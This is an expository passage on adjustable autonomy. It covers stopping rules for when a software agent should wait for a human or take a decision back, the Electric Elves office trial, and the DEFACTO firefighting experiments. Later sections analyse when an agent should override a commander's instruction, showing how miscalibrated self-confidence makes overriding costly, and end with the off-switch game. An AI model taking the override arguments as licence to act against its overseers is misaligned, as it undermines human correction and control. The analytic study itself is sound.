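Mandelbaum and Shimkin (2000), in *A model for rational abandonments from invisible queues*, derived the same rule for telephone callers on hold who don't know how many people are ahead of them. A caller who hangs up gets nothing, so the full value of the service replaces Q(H) − Q(A). Mandelbaum and Shimkin also proved that, among callers who expect the same waits, those who value their time more relative to the service never hold longer than the others.

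The rule depends only on the harm from waiting another minute, not on losses already incurred. An agent that has lost three buildings while waiting has no reason to wait longer to justify the loss or to stop waiting because of it.

If the agent gets better at the decision while it waits, the rate at which Q(A) is rising is a further benefit of waiting and belongs on the left-hand side of the inequality. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models software agents that share one intermittently available person. While a question is pending, an agent can search existing records and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. It can also work on parts of the task that do not depend on the answer, so that the wait delays the task less. It cannot do both in the same period, so searching delays its other work.

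### Why a time-out needs a reason

Suppose that the wait cost grows at a steady rate and that the chance per minute of an answer never changes. Then both sides of the inequality stay constant. If the left side is larger when the agent asks, it stays larger, so the agent should never time out and take the decision back, however high the total wait cost becomes. If the right side is larger, the agent should not have asked.

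This applies to requests queued for a busy commander. In the single-server model of the previous section, the chance per minute of an answer stays the same however long a request has waited. After a long silence, the queue was probably longer than average to begin with, but the request has also moved forward, and the two effects cancel exactly. If the team loses half a building for every minute an engine waits, the engine should ask and wait as long as it takes when the commander is busy half the time, but should not ask at all when the commander is busy 90 per cent of the time.

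Mandelbaum and Shimkin found that rational callers in such a queue would either hang up as soon as they heard that they had to wait or stay until someone answered. If some of the other callers give up, the chance of an answer rises over time, so hanging up midway makes even less sense. But real callers do hang up midway. In AT&T studies they cite, 44 per cent of callers hung up within 15 seconds and 69 per cent within 30.

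Mandelbaum and Shimkin thought it more likely that the model left something out than that callers were behaving irrationally. People who have waited a long time start to doubt that anyone will answer, so the revised model included a small chance that the system had lost the call without the caller knowing and would never connect it. Hanging up after a while could then be rational. Mandelbaum and Shimkin found a historical case in Stockholm, where subscribers who had made dialling errors heard no ringing tone and could have waited forever.

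### Costs that speed up

An accelerating wait cost can also justify a time-out, even if the chance of an answer stays constant. Suppose that the human's decision is worth 10, the agent's is worth 6, and the human takes five minutes to reply on average, which gives a 0.2 chance of a reply per minute. Each minute of waiting then has an expected benefit of 0.2 × (10 − 6) = 0.8. If the wait cost is 0.05t², as in the spreading fire, it rises at a rate of 0.1t per minute. That rate reaches 0.8 at minute 8, when the agent should stop waiting and make the decision itself.

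In this example, deciding alone is worth 6, waiting without limit is worth 7.5, and waiting with an eight-minute time-out is worth about 8.0. The agent reaches the time-out only about one time in five, but those are the cases where waiting without limit would have led to the largest losses.

Scerri and colleagues work through a version in which the wait cost is ωe^(ωt), where ω sets both its size and how fast it grows. They chose the exponential form because it makes a long delay much worse than a short one and keeps the mathematics simple. If ρ is the constant chance per minute of an answer, the stopping rule gives a best time-out of

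T = ln{ρ [Q(H) − Q(A)] ÷ ω²} ÷ ω.

With the same qualities and reply time as above, the best time-out is about 15 minutes if ω is 0.2 and 4 minutes if ω is 0.4. At 0.9 the result is negative, so the agent should not ask.

In *Rational Abandonment from Tele-Queues*, Shimkin and Mandelbaum (2004) likewise found that it can be rational for callers to hang up after a while if each additional minute of waiting is worse than the one before, even if there is no chance that the system has lost their call.

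### When silence suggests absence

An agent often does not know whether the person it is asking is at their desk. Suppose the person is there with probability 0.8 and replies in five minutes on average, or is away with probability 0.2 and replies in an hour on average. Scerri and colleagues used these averages for replies at a workstation and on a hand-held computer, respectively. In either place, the chance of a reply in the next minute is the same however long the agent has already waited. The human's decision is again worth 10 and the agent's 6, and each minute of waiting reduces the value by 0.5.

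The chance that no answer has come by minute t is

S(t) = 0.8e^(−t/5) + 0.2e^(−t/60).

The average reply time is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 60 = 16 minutes, so waiting without limit is worth 10 − 0.5 × 16 = 2. Deciding alone is worth 6, so on that comparison the agent should not ask.

With a time-out at T minutes, the strategy is worth

10 − 4 × S(T) − 0.5 × (average time spent waiting, up to T).

The second term is what the team loses when the agent has to decide for itself. The stopping rule gives the best T. Since the human's decision is worth 4 more than the agent's, the agent should wait until the chance per minute of an answer falls to 0.5 ÷ 4 = 0.125. This happens after about 5.6 minutes. By then, the chance that no answer has come is 0.443 and the average wait is 3.76 minutes, so the strategy is worth

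10 − 4 × 0.443 − 0.5 × 3.76 = 6.35.

The table shows how the agent's position changes as it waits. The second and third columns describe an agent that has had no answer by the given time, and the last column gives the value of the whole strategy with a time-out at that time.

| Time-out | Chance that the person is at their desk | Value of waiting, per minute | Value of the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
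| 0 min (decide alone) | 80% | 0.65 | 6.00 |
| 2 min | 73% | 0.61 | 6.23 |
| 5.6 min | 59% | 0.50 | 6.35 |
| 10 min | 39% | 0.35 | 6.24 |
| 15 min | 20% | 0.22 | 5.99 |
| 30 min | 2% | 0.08 | 5.15 |
| None | – | – | 2.00 |

The agent stops waiting when the chance of an answer no longer justifies waiting longer, even though the person is still more likely than not to be at their desk. Any time-out between two and ten minutes gives at least 6.2, so the exact moment makes little difference within that range. But with a time-out of 15 minutes, the team does slightly worse than if the agent had never asked.

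Knowing where the person is would help more than any adjustment to the time-out. An agent that knew this would ask and wait without limit if the person was at their desk, which is worth 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, and decide alone if the person was away, which is worth 6. The average is 0.8 × 7.5 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.2, compared with 6.35 for the best time-out without this information.

An agent can make the wrong choice if it applies the stopping rule only to the next moment. People need time to notice a request, so the chance of an answer is close to zero at first, then rises, and falls again if they are away. Suppose nobody in the example can reply within the first 30 seconds. An agent that weighed the harm and benefit of waiting one more second would never ask, because no answer could arrive in that second. But asking with a time-out at about 6.1 minutes is worth 6.35 − 0.25 = 6.10, more than deciding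 alone. If the initial delay is a minute, the value falls to 5.85 and the agent should not ask.

Shimkin and Mandelbaum call it myopic to stop waiting as soon as the expected value begins to fall. They consider this behavior plausible for callers, who may decide from moment to moment and know little about long waits. An agent that has the full response time distribution can avoid this mistake by comparing complete strategies, including never asking.

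### When an extra step helps

Scerri and colleagues proved three lemmas about when a longer strategy is better than a shorter one.

By the first lemma, a strategy that leaves the decision with someone else should end with the agent taking it back if, at some moment, the expected cost of further waiting exceeds the difference in decision quality. Deciding at that moment gives up the better decision but avoids a larger expected waiting cost. In the example with the absent person, the expected wait at the start is 16 minutes, with a cost of 8, while the difference in quality is only 4. The agent should therefore take the decision back at some point, and the stopping rule gives the time. After 5.6 minutes of silence, the expected further wait has risen to more than 27 minutes.

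The expected cost in this lemma must be an average over the cases in which no answer has come yet. Scerri and colleagues' inequality omits that condition, though their explanation implies it.

The second lemma is that adding a coordination change is worthwhile if and only if it reduces the expected wait cost by more than the change itself costs. This is because a change has no other benefit to the team in this model, such as helping the commander decide better or respond faster.

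Gaining time is therefore useless when the losses from waiting grow at a constant rate. If a fire destroys half a building per minute, setting the clock back eight minutes doesn't change that rate. Gaining time helps only if the losses have been accelerating, or if it returns the team to a time before they began, as when an agent postpones a meeting before anyone has arrived.

Scerri and colleagues plotted the value of a coordination change for exponential waiting costs and found that it was highest when the chance of a reply was neither very low nor very high. If the person is unlikely to answer even with the extra time, the team bears the cost of the change and gains nothing. If the person is about to answer anyway, little waiting remains, so reducing its cost helps little.

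The spreading fire shows the same pattern. Suppose the agent asks, waits until its best time-out, and then makes one coordination change that resets the clock to the moment of asking. The table gives the gain before subtracting any loss from making the change.

| Average reply time | Chance that the agent needs the change | Gain if it does | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 min | 1% | 3.11 | 0.04 |
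| 5 min | 20% | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| 7 min | 44% | 1.27 | 0.56 |
| 10 min | 67% | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| 20 min | 90% | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 40 min | 98% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

An agent almost never needs more time when its commander replies in three minutes on average. When the commander takes 40 minutes on average, the agent nearly always needs more time, but it is very unlikely to get an answer even with the longest delay it can justify.

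By the third lemma, no fixed number of coordination changes is best for every problem. For any number, some combination of wait costs, reply times and decision qualities makes exactly that many optimal. One reason is that the penalty for a change can rise each time, since people mind the third postponement of a meeting more than the first. In the row for five-minute replies, a change is worth 2.00 to an agent that needs one. If the penalties for the first three changes are 1, 1.5 and 3, the agent should be prepared to make two. If the penalty stayed at 1, the agent should make another change whenever it ran out of time.

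A second change soon after the first also gains less, because the costs are already growing slowly again, and a change after the deadline gains nothing. Scerri and colleagues add that a series of small changes may cost more than a single large one, which an agent can miss if it considers only its next step.

### How often longer strategies are best

None of the lemmas shows that complicated strategies are usually better. When Scerri and colleagues compared HDA with H for different reply times and rates of cost growth, each was better in some conditions.

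Scerri and colleagues generated random problems to see how common the complicated cases were. Each problem had between 3 and 25 people and agents who could make the decision, each with a random decision quality and a random but constant chance per minute of replying. In every problem, one agent could decide instantly but had the lowest decision quality. The penalty for waiting grew exponentially at a rate that varied between problems, and the penalty for a coordination change and the time it gained were also random. They found the optimal strategy for each problem.

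The best strategy contained more than one transfer of control in 70 per cent of cases, and it usually had fewer than eight actions. When the harm from waiting grew very slowly, most of the best strategies had a single step, handing the decision to whoever made it best. When the harm grew fast, most had two steps, in which the agent gave the best decision-maker a brief chance to decide and then took over. Strategies with several transfers and coordination changes were most common between these extremes.

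The 70 per cent figure depends on how Scerri and colleagues chose the random values. The harm from waiting always grew at an increasing rate, which is one of the conditions that justify a time-out, and an agent was always ready to take over at once. If the harm had grown at a steady rate and the chance of a reply had stayed constant, a time-out would never have followed a justified request. The figure also shows only how often a longer strategy was best, not by how much. In the example with the absent person, the best time-out gained only 0.35 over deciding alone.

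Longer strategies also limit the damage in bad conditions. In a separate comparison, Scerri and colleagues found that the expected utility of HDHA fell much less sharply than that of H when wait costs were high and a reply was unlikely.

They also applied the model to the study of neglected robots by Goodrich and others. They represented each of the study's four control systems as a strategy and calculated performance curves, which were similar in shape to the measured ones. This is weak evidence for the model because they already knew the results when they chose how to represent each system, and they compared the curves only qualitatively.

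### Assumptions behind the model

The model treats each decision in isolation, so it ignores how the agent's other requests and other agents' decisions affect the best strategy. Scerri and colleagues give the example of an agent that could avoid asking its user about a meeting that another agent is about to postpone. They left such interactions to future work. *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination* (Scerri, Sycara and Tambe, 2004) later applied transfer-of-control strategies to a large group of drones with few human supervisors. In this approach, a software agent moves around the group to get human input or make the decision itself.

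Research on telephone queues has studied these interactions in more depth. If one caller hangs up, those behind get an answer sooner and have more reason to stay. Mandelbaum and Shimkin therefore looked for an equilibrium, in which each caller's time-out is the best response to the waits that everyone's time-outs produce. If every extra minute of waiting is equally bad for a caller, there is exactly one equilibrium. Shimkin and Mandelbaum warn that there may be more than one if each extra minute is worse than the last, so ten fire engines asking the same commander could settle into different patterns of waiting even with identical fires.

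The model also lets the agent ask only one person at a time, although asking two at once might bring a quicker answer. It transfers whole decisions, so the agent can't take partial advice and make the choice itself, or act at once and let the person reverse it. Scerri and colleagues suggest both as extensions. The model doesn't include discussion, so the commander's answer is final even if the agent has reason to think it is wrong.

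The most demanding assumption is that the agent knows the decision qualities, the wait cost and above all the response time distribution. An average reply time is not enough. Suppose two agents correctly apply the stopping rule to the person who might be away. One has only dealt with the person at their desk, so it expects a constant 0.2 chance of a reply per minute. It asks, waits without limit and expects a result worth 7.5, but on average it gets 2. The other knows the correct average of 16 minutes but assumes that the chance of a reply is constant. Waiting then seems worth 4 ÷ 16 = 0.25 per minute, half the wait cost, so this agent never asks and gets 6. An agent can find the time-out worth 6.35 only if it knows how the chance of a reply falls as the silence continues.

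## The Electric Elves office trial

Scerri and colleagues turned to transfer-of-control strategies after a simpler design failed in their own office. In 2000, a group at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute built Electric Elves, a team of software agents that handled some of a research group's everyday arrangements. Each member had a personal agent named Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. When its user was running late for a meeting, Friday could postpone it and inform the other Fridays, which informed their users. It could also order lunch or offer its user as a speaker at a research meeting.

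*Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) describes how Friday inferred its user's location from the user's calendar and computer activity, infrared signals inside the building, and a GPS receiver outside it. Friday could ask the user questions through a dialogue box on a workstation, or by sending them to a mobile phone or hand-held computer. Even with these sources, it was often uncertain where its user was or what the user intended to do.

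The agents filled presentation slots by auction. In each bid, an agent stated whether a user was able and willing to give the talk, and either an auctioneer agent or the human team leader chose the speaker. One reason to involve the leader was that a series of sensible-looking choices could give the job to the same person every week.

The most frequent and most difficult decision was whether a user would reach a meeting on time. The joint activity was the meeting, Friday's role was to get its user there when the others arrived, and the main coordination change was to postpone the meeting. The user usually knew best whether they would be on time, but while Friday waited for an answer, everyone else might already be in the meeting room.

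### Two decision trees and a time-out

The first design followed an earlier scheduling assistant called CAP and used decision trees. A decision tree is a branching series of questions that leads to a conclusion about a case, and a program can learn one from past examples. For each decision, Friday recorded about a dozen facts, such as the time of the meeting, the number of people attending and the user's location. It then asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions itself in future. It used the first set of answers to learn a tree for choosing an action, and the second to learn a tree for choosing whether to ask.

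Early results were promising but rested on very little data. *Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip* (Scerri, Tambe and colleagues, 2000) describes a two-week pilot with five users and gives results for two of them. One user's agent had 20 examples to learn from and stopped making mistakes after the first ten meetings, and its user let it make all the decisions. The other agent had ten examples and kept making mistakes, apparently because its user, who gave it no autonomy, chose a different remedy for almost every meeting.

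In the first version, an agent that had learned to ask would wait indefinitely for the user's answer, while colleagues waited at the meeting room. Sometimes the user never replied. The designers therefore added a five-minute time-out, after which Friday did whatever the first decision tree recommended.

This helped, but five minutes gives someone away from their desk little time to reply. In the earlier example, replies took an average of five minutes at a workstation and an hour on a hand-held computer. At those rates, 37 per cent of workstation requests and 92 per cent of hand-held requests would still be unanswered after five minutes. For a user out of the office, the agent was in effect deciding alone. With someone like the second user in the pilot, it would also be acting on predictions that the user had good reason not to trust.

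When the system began to run around the clock, it made several serious mistakes. Scerri and colleagues list four.

| What Friday did | Fault in the design |
|---|---|
| Cancelled its user's meeting with the division director | It had generalised too far from its examples, and nothing in the tree reflected how costly a wrong cancellation would be |
| Cancelled the group's weekly research meeting | The time-out forced it to choose when it could not choose well |
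| Postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time | It applied a learned rule correctly, but did not plan ahead or count the nuisance to others |
| Volunteered its user for a talk he did not want to give | It had generalised too far, and after asking him it timed out and followed the bad rule |

Fifty postponements of five minutes add up to about four hours, which a single longer postponement could have covered. In the other three cases, Friday could have gained time by postponing or leaving the matter open, but its design gave it no way to compare the harm of doing so with the harm of a wrong decision.

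Scerri and colleagues accept that the trees might have learned to handle such cases, but only with very large amounts of training data. Meetings with a director are also rare, so an agent that learns from examples will have the fewest examples of the meetings where mistakes are most serious.

In the notation of the previous section, the first version followed H and the second followed H(5)A. According to the model, the second did well on some decisions and badly on others because taking the decision back after five minutes is reasonable when the agent decides almost as well as the user, but not when the user's decision is worth ten times the agent's, as the designers estimated for some meetings. A fixed rule can still work in an office where reply times and the consequences of delay or error hardly vary.

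### The meeting-delay decision process

The replacement was a Markov decision process for each meeting. Its states record the meeting's original time, the current time relative to the start, whether the meeting has taken place, where the user is and whether the user has replied. Each process has 2,800 states, mostly because it divides time very finely. Friday cannot observe when the user will arrive, so the process uses the user's location as a proxy. A user who is still outside the department just before the start is unlikely to be on time.

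In each state, Friday can ask the user, wait, postpone the meeting by one of several lengths of time, cancel it, or announce that the user will or will not attend. Transition probabilities cover both the chance of a reply and the chance that the user moves, for example from the office to the meeting room. In outline, the reward is

value of the user's reply − λ₁ × cost of rescheduling − λ₂ × cost of keeping people waiting + λ₃ × value of the meeting − λ₄ × cost of contacting the user.

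The λs are weights that the designers set. The meeting has some value if it takes place without the user and more if the user attends. Contacting the user carries a penalty, which is larger for a phone call than for a dialogue box on the workstation, so the agent has a reason not to ask when it can manage alone.

The penalty for rescheduling depends on how many people are attending, how long the postponement is, how soon the meeting was due to start and how often Friday has already moved it. In an invented example, three successive five-minute postponements carry penalties of 1, 2 and 4, while a single 15-minute postponement carries a penalty of 2. An agent that looks ahead will choose the single postponement. The designers also made the penalty for a fourth postponement infinite, so Friday could never move a meeting more than three times.

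Chalupsky and colleagues give an example of the resulting behaviour. If the user has not arrived five minutes before the meeting, Friday asks what to do. At the scheduled start it is still waiting for a reply. Five minutes after the start, if the user has neither replied nor appeared, it postpones the meeting by 15 minutes. The old design would also have acted by then, but it might have cancelled the meeting. The new design penalises a wrong cancellation so heavily that Friday asks the user before considering one.

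#### Rules set by users

Some users knew things about their habits that the designers did not, but few people could express that knowledge as probabilities and rewards. Scerri and colleagues therefore let users add constraints through a simple form. Users could forbid a state, and some ruled out any postponement that would move a meeting to lunchtime. They could also forbid an action in certain states, or require the agent to reach a given state or take a given action.

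If a user forbids every action in some state, the agent treats the state itself as forbidden, along with any earlier action that might lead to it. When comparing policies, the agent first avoids breaking prohibitions, then meets as many requirements as it can, and only then maximises expected utility. Scerri and colleagues proved that this procedure gives a policy that satisfies all the constraints whenever one exists. If a prohibition and a requirement conflict, the agent obeys the prohibition and can warn the user about the conflict.

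To test the effect, the researchers combined all the users' constraints, ten in total, and applied them to a 2,760-state version of the process. The constraints ruled out 1,180 states and reduced the average number of actions available in the others from 3.3 to 2.5. Finding the best policy took 28 per cent less time, and 53 per cent less in an enlarged process with 4,400 states. Each user had supplied fewer than ten constraints, and even all ten left the agent with many possible strategies.

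A constraint can also remove the protection against a user who doesn't respond. Some users forbade Friday to do anything but ask in certain situations, such as when they were in their office at the time of a meeting, because they knew they would always answer. If such a user steps out without Friday noticing, it can only keep asking, and the people in the meeting room are left waiting, as they were with the first design.

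### Seven months of use

Ten people used Electric Elves between June and December 2000, with five to ten personal agents running at any time. Scerri and colleagues report that the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. Some users had fewer than 20, and others had more than 250. For most users, about half the meetings moved, counting regular meetings cancelled because of travel. The agent usually made at least half of those changes autonomously.

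Chalupsky and colleagues give different totals for what appears to be the same trial. They count 1,128 meetings, of which a quarter (285) moved. Agents moved 230 of these (81 per cent) and people moved 55 by hand. Neither account explains the difference in totals. Both sets of counts show that agents often acted alone and people often intervened, but not how many of the agents' decisions were right.

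Chalupsky and colleagues list eight auctions for presentation slots. The agents settled six, and a person settled the other two in unusual circumstances such as a visitor's arrival. The agents did not wait for everyone to bid. One auction closed with only four bids from nine people, and another went to someone whose bid marked him as willing but not capable.

Group members sent each other far fewer emails about late arrivals and no longer had to recruit speakers by email. The agents ordered lunch so often that the owner of a local sandwich shop wondered whether to start marketing to computers. But users felt they had less privacy because their agents posted their locations on a web page. Some began to arrive a minute or two early so that their agent would not decide they were late and postpone the meeting.

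The main evidence for the new design is that its agents never repeated the four serious mistakes. Scerri and colleagues report that the remaining errors were typically minor, such as handing a decision to the user a few minutes sooner than necessary. They call the agents' decisions reasonable but not always optimal, and acknowledge that users' opinions are too subjective to establish what the optimal decisions were.

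This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that planning made the difference. The designers never ran the old and new versions side by side, and they chose the new penalties after seeing what had gone wrong. One of the four mistakes, postponing a meeting 50 times, could not happen again because Friday was now limited to three postponements. Adding the same limit to the decision trees would have prevented that mistake without any planning, and a heavy penalty for cancelling might have prevented two more.

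The users were also an unusually favourable group. They worked together and understood how the agents made decisions, and several of them had built the agents. Two of the designers, Tambe and Pynadath, were the users in three of the four early failures. People in an ordinary office might answer an agent less often, or be less forgiving when it moves their meeting.

### Comparing the agents with the model

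Scerri and colleagues also checked whether the agents followed the strategies that ranked highest in their mathematical model. They estimated reply times, wait costs and decision qualities for the office, then calculated the expected utility of four simple strategies. The comparison covers only meetings in which the user stayed in one place, because the model does not account for movement. The utility values have no natural unit.

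| Meeting and user's location | A | H | HA | HDA | Strategy the agent followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 | DDHDA |
| Small, away from the department | 14.8 | −6 × 10⁷ | 31.4 | 28.0 | DDHA |
| Small, at the meeting place | 14.8 | −2 × 10⁵ | 39.2 | 39.1 | HA |
| Large, in the office | 14.6 | −7 × 10¹² | 30.74 | 30.65 | DDHA |
| Large, away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 | DDHA |
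| Large, at the meeting place | 14.5 | −7 × 10¹⁴ | 25.1 | 23.5 | HA |

The user participated actively in the small meetings and passively in the large ones. Asking without a time-out leads to very large losses in every row, though much of their size is due to the assumption that wait costs grow exponentially.

The agent gets most of the benefit from asking the user to decide and being ready to take the decision back. For a small meeting with the user in the office, this raises the value from 14.8 to 41.9. Postponing the meeting after asking adds another 0.15 in that case but lowers the value in the other five. When the user is away and the meeting is large, asking has no more value than deciding alone.

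The agents' strategies match the best one in each row if the initial postponements are left out. Scerri and colleagues explain that the agents postponed to gain time and reduce uncertainty before asking, which the model does not represent. Leaving out two postponements is a large omission when the limit is three. The model and the decision process also use the same estimates, so the match shows that the program did what the theory recommended, but not that the estimates were right for the people in the office.

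The model was more useful for the auctions. It predicts that a single strategy is enough for every case if the costs and response times hardly change. The research meetings were similar from week to week, and the overall pattern of bids was fairly steady, although individuals varied. The designers therefore replaced the decision process for closing an auction with three lines of code that followed HA, using the number of bids to estimate how good the agent's choice would be.

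They tested the new code on the logs of three past auctions. The decision process had closed them with 25, 14 and 29 per cent of the available time remaining, and the three lines would have closed them with 26, 20 and 23 per cent remaining. In a four-day auction, the largest of these differences is about six hours. The test was small, but it suggests that a model can be useful even if the finished agent doesn't need to run it.

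### Why requests peak at intermediate costs

The designers also varied the weights in the reward function, solved the process again each time, and counted the states in which the best action was to ask the user. As the penalty for rescheduling increased, that number rose and then fell.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose Friday estimates a 0.4 chance that its user will be late, and a late arrival carries a penalty of 10 for the waiting colleagues if the meeting has not moved. The expected penalty for leaving the meeting alone is then 4. An agent that decides by itself will postpone only if the penalty for postponing is less than 4. A user who replies knows whether they will be late, so the meeting moves only when it needs to.

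| Cost of postponing | Expected cost if Friday decides | Expected cost if the user replies | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 12 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

When postponing a meeting does little harm, Friday can do it as a precaution. When postponing does a lot of harm, Friday should leave the meeting as scheduled, whatever the user says. The user's knowledge is most useful in between, where the two choices are about equally good. If interrupting the user carries a penalty of 1, Friday should ask only in the second row.

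The number of requests also rose and then fell as the value placed on colleagues' time increased, but for a different reason. Suppose the penalty for postponing is still 4, and the penalty for waiting for a reply is a tenth of the penalty for a late arrival. If the late-arrival penalty is only 3, postponing is never worthwhile, so Friday has no reason to ask. If it is 10, asking saves 2.4 and waiting adds 1, so Friday should ask. If it is 30, asking still saves 2.4 but waiting adds 3, so Friday should postpone the meeting without asking, even though its own judgement is no better than before.

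Requests also became rarer as users took longer to reply or as interrupting them became more disruptive. The drop was fairly sudden at a threshold, with little change on either side. Near the settings that Electric Elves used, small changes to the weights barely affected the policy. Elsewhere they could affect it greatly, especially when the designers varied the value of holding the meeting without the user, so another office could not copy the settings and assume that small errors would be harmless.

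For these results, the designers counted the states in which a policy would have Friday ask the user, regardless of how common those states were. A policy with twice as many such states would not necessarily interrupt anyone twice as often.

### The assumption that replies are correct

The meeting-delay process accounts for replies that never arrive, but not for replies that are wrong. If a user asks for a 15-minute postponement, the process assumes that the user will be there when the meeting starts. But a user stuck in traffic may be guessing and could easily underestimate the delay. Friday would then move the meeting as instructed, and the others would arrive at the new time and have to wait again.

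The assumption may have done little harm among colleagues answering questions about their own movements. It is less safe when people judge a situation they can't see clearly. *RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008) points to disaster-response simulations in which human advice sometimes made a team of agents perform worse.

Wrong answers also make asking less valuable. In the row of the example where postponing costs 4, asking gains 2.4 if the user is always right, but only 1.4 if one reply in five is wrong and Friday follows all of them. With an interruption cost of 1, asking stops being worthwhile once about 29 per cent of replies are wrong. An agent that treats every reply as correct will still keep asking and following the answers.

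## When an agent should follow an instruction it thinks is wrong

In DEFACTO, the firefighting system behind the commander example, a person had to judge burning buildings from a map. Schurr and colleagues tested it in 2005 and expected the person to help, because an earlier study had concluded that human involvement always benefits a team of agents.

### The DEFACTO experiments

In earlier work on transfer-of-control strategies, a single agent handed over a single decision. DEFACTO's strategies could apply to the whole team, which was deciding which engines to send to which fires.

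| Strategy | Who assigns the engines |
|---|---|
| Agents only | The agents keep every decision |
| Person only | The person gets every decision at once |
| Agent first | Each agent acts alone and passes on any task that it cannot do immediately |
| Team first | A task goes round all the agents, and the person gets it only if none of them can take it |

After two hours of practice, three volunteers each did 27 runs of 15 minutes. They used each of the three strategies that involved a human three times with 4, 6 and 10 fire engines. Every run began with the same fires. The volunteers saw a flat map and a list of the tasks the agents had handed over. DEFACTO had maps of a densely built block in Kobe, Japan, and of the more open campus of the University of Southern California, but Schurr and colleagues do not say which one they used for these runs.

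With four engines, the agents alone saved 50 buildings, and the strategies that included a person saved more. With ten engines, the agents alone saved more buildings than any strategy that included a person, for two of the three participants. The paper gives the other totals only as graphs.

The agents working alone saved more buildings with each increase in engines. But under the agent-first and team-first strategies, two of the participants unexpectedly saved fewer buildings with six engines than with four. Their results recovered with ten engines.

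Schurr and colleagues' mathematical model could account for the first surprise. It assumes that the person makes better assignments than the agents but starts later and can direct only a limited number of engines effectively. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the person's assignments are worth 1.5 times as much as the agents' and that the person can direct up to six engines. With four engines, the person achieves 4 × 1.5 = 6 and the agents achieve 4, but with ten engines, the person achieves only 6 × 1.5 = 9 and the agents achieve 10.

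This model cannot explain the fall at six engines, because in it an extra engine never makes things worse. Schurr, Marecki and colleagues (2005), in *The DEFACTO System*, looked for the cause in the records of the same experiment. Participants effectively directed about the same number of engines when they had six as when they had four. The table shows how many assignments participants made.

| Participant | Agent first, 4 engines | Agent first, 6 engines | Team first, 4 engines | Team first, 6 engines |
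|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 118 | 128 | 104 | 83 |
| 2 | 146 | 144 | 109 | 120 |
| 3 | 133 | 136 | 116 | 58 |

Schurr and colleagues concluded that people made about as many assignments as before, but worse ones. With six engines, participants sent fewer engines to each fire, and in the simulation, fires fought by fewer engines burn longer and are less likely to go out. This explanation fits the agent-first results, but it fits the third participant's team-first results less well, because that person made only half as many assignments with six engines as with four. With three participants and three runs per condition, the fall at six engines may also be partly due to chance or to the habits of two people.

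#### The information gap

The commander may know about the hospital, while the agent beside the fire may know about the fallen wall. In their later paper on RIAACT, Schurr and colleagues argue that it may be impossible to show the person each agent's surroundings accurately and in time, so the person will sometimes give wrong instructions.

In another DEFACTO test, twenty people who knew the university campus assigned fire engines to two burning buildings using the flat map, and then saw the same scene in three dimensions. Schurr and colleagues report that 90 per cent changed their assignment. Most of them evidently saw something they thought relevant that the map had not shown, although some may have changed their minds because the researchers showed them the scene again. The test did not measure whether the new assignments were better.

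The agents lack information too, so a disagreement alone does not show who is missing information. Schurr and colleagues concluded that a team of agents can neither blindly accept nor blindly reject human input.

### What a disagreement reveals

Suppose that there are two fires, that one of them is the right choice, and that the commander and the engine's agent make their mistakes independently. The commander is right 90 per cent of the time and the agent 80 per cent. They disagree when exactly one of them is right. The chance that only the commander is right is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the chance that only the agent is right is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The commander is therefore right in

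0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.08) = 69 per cent of disagreements.

If pressure lowers the commander's accuracy to 70 per cent, the agent is usually the one who is right.

| Commander's accuracy | Agent's accuracy | How often they disagree | Commander right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 26% | 69% |
| 70% | 80% | 38% | 37% |
| 70% | 60% | 46% | 61% |

In general, when the commander and the agent disagree, the more accurate of the two is right most of the time. To decide whether to override, which means acting against an instruction it has received and understood, an agent therefore needs an estimate of its own accuracy as well as the commander's.

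An agent's estimate of its own accuracy may be wrong. For example, an agent may be right 60 per cent of the time, although its designers measured 80 per cent in easier conditions. If its commander is right 70 per cent of the time, the agent calculates that the commander is right in only 37 per cent of their disagreements, so it always overrides the commander. The true figure is 61 per cent. The team therefore makes the right choice 60 per cent of the time, but would have done so 70 per cent of the time if the agent had always obeyed.

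The agent could notice that it disagrees with the commander in 46 per cent of cases instead of the expected 38. But over a hundred decisions, that difference could easily be chance. The agent also couldn't tell from it who is at fault, because an agent that is right 80 per cent of the time and a commander who is right 57 per cent of the time would disagree just as often.

A commander's and an agent's mistakes are seldom fully independent, since both may rely on the same outdated map. If the commander is right 90 per cent of the time and the agent 80 per cent, independent mistakes would make both wrong in 2 per cent of cases. If both are instead wrong in 8 per cent, the commander is right in 86 per cent of their disagreements. Shared mistakes usually produce agreement, so the remaining disagreements favour the more accurate side more strongly than they would if mistakes were independent.

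Average accuracy can also be misleading in a particular case. An agent whose camera shows a collapsed wall is far more than 80 per cent reliable about whether the street is open, even if it is poor at choosing between fires. If there is time, the agent can tell the commander about the wall before deciding whether to obey.

### The argument from the off switch

Some researchers have argued that a well-designed machine would defer to people because it is uncertain, without a separate rule that makes it obey. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that is considering an action but does not know the action's value to a person, *U*. The robot can act at once, which yields *U*, switch itself off, which yields 0, or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

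Suppose that a fire engine's agent proposes to knock down an empty house to make a firebreak. It believes there is a 0.7 chance that this will save five buildings on balance and a 0.3 chance that it will lose five. Acting at once is worth

0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 buildings.

A commander who always knows the right answer will allow the firebreak when it helps and forbid it when it doesn't, so waiting is worth

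0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 0 = 3.5 buildings.

The agent does better to wait, even though it thinks its plan is probably good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad. They compare this to the theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. The result depends on several premises, any of which can fail.

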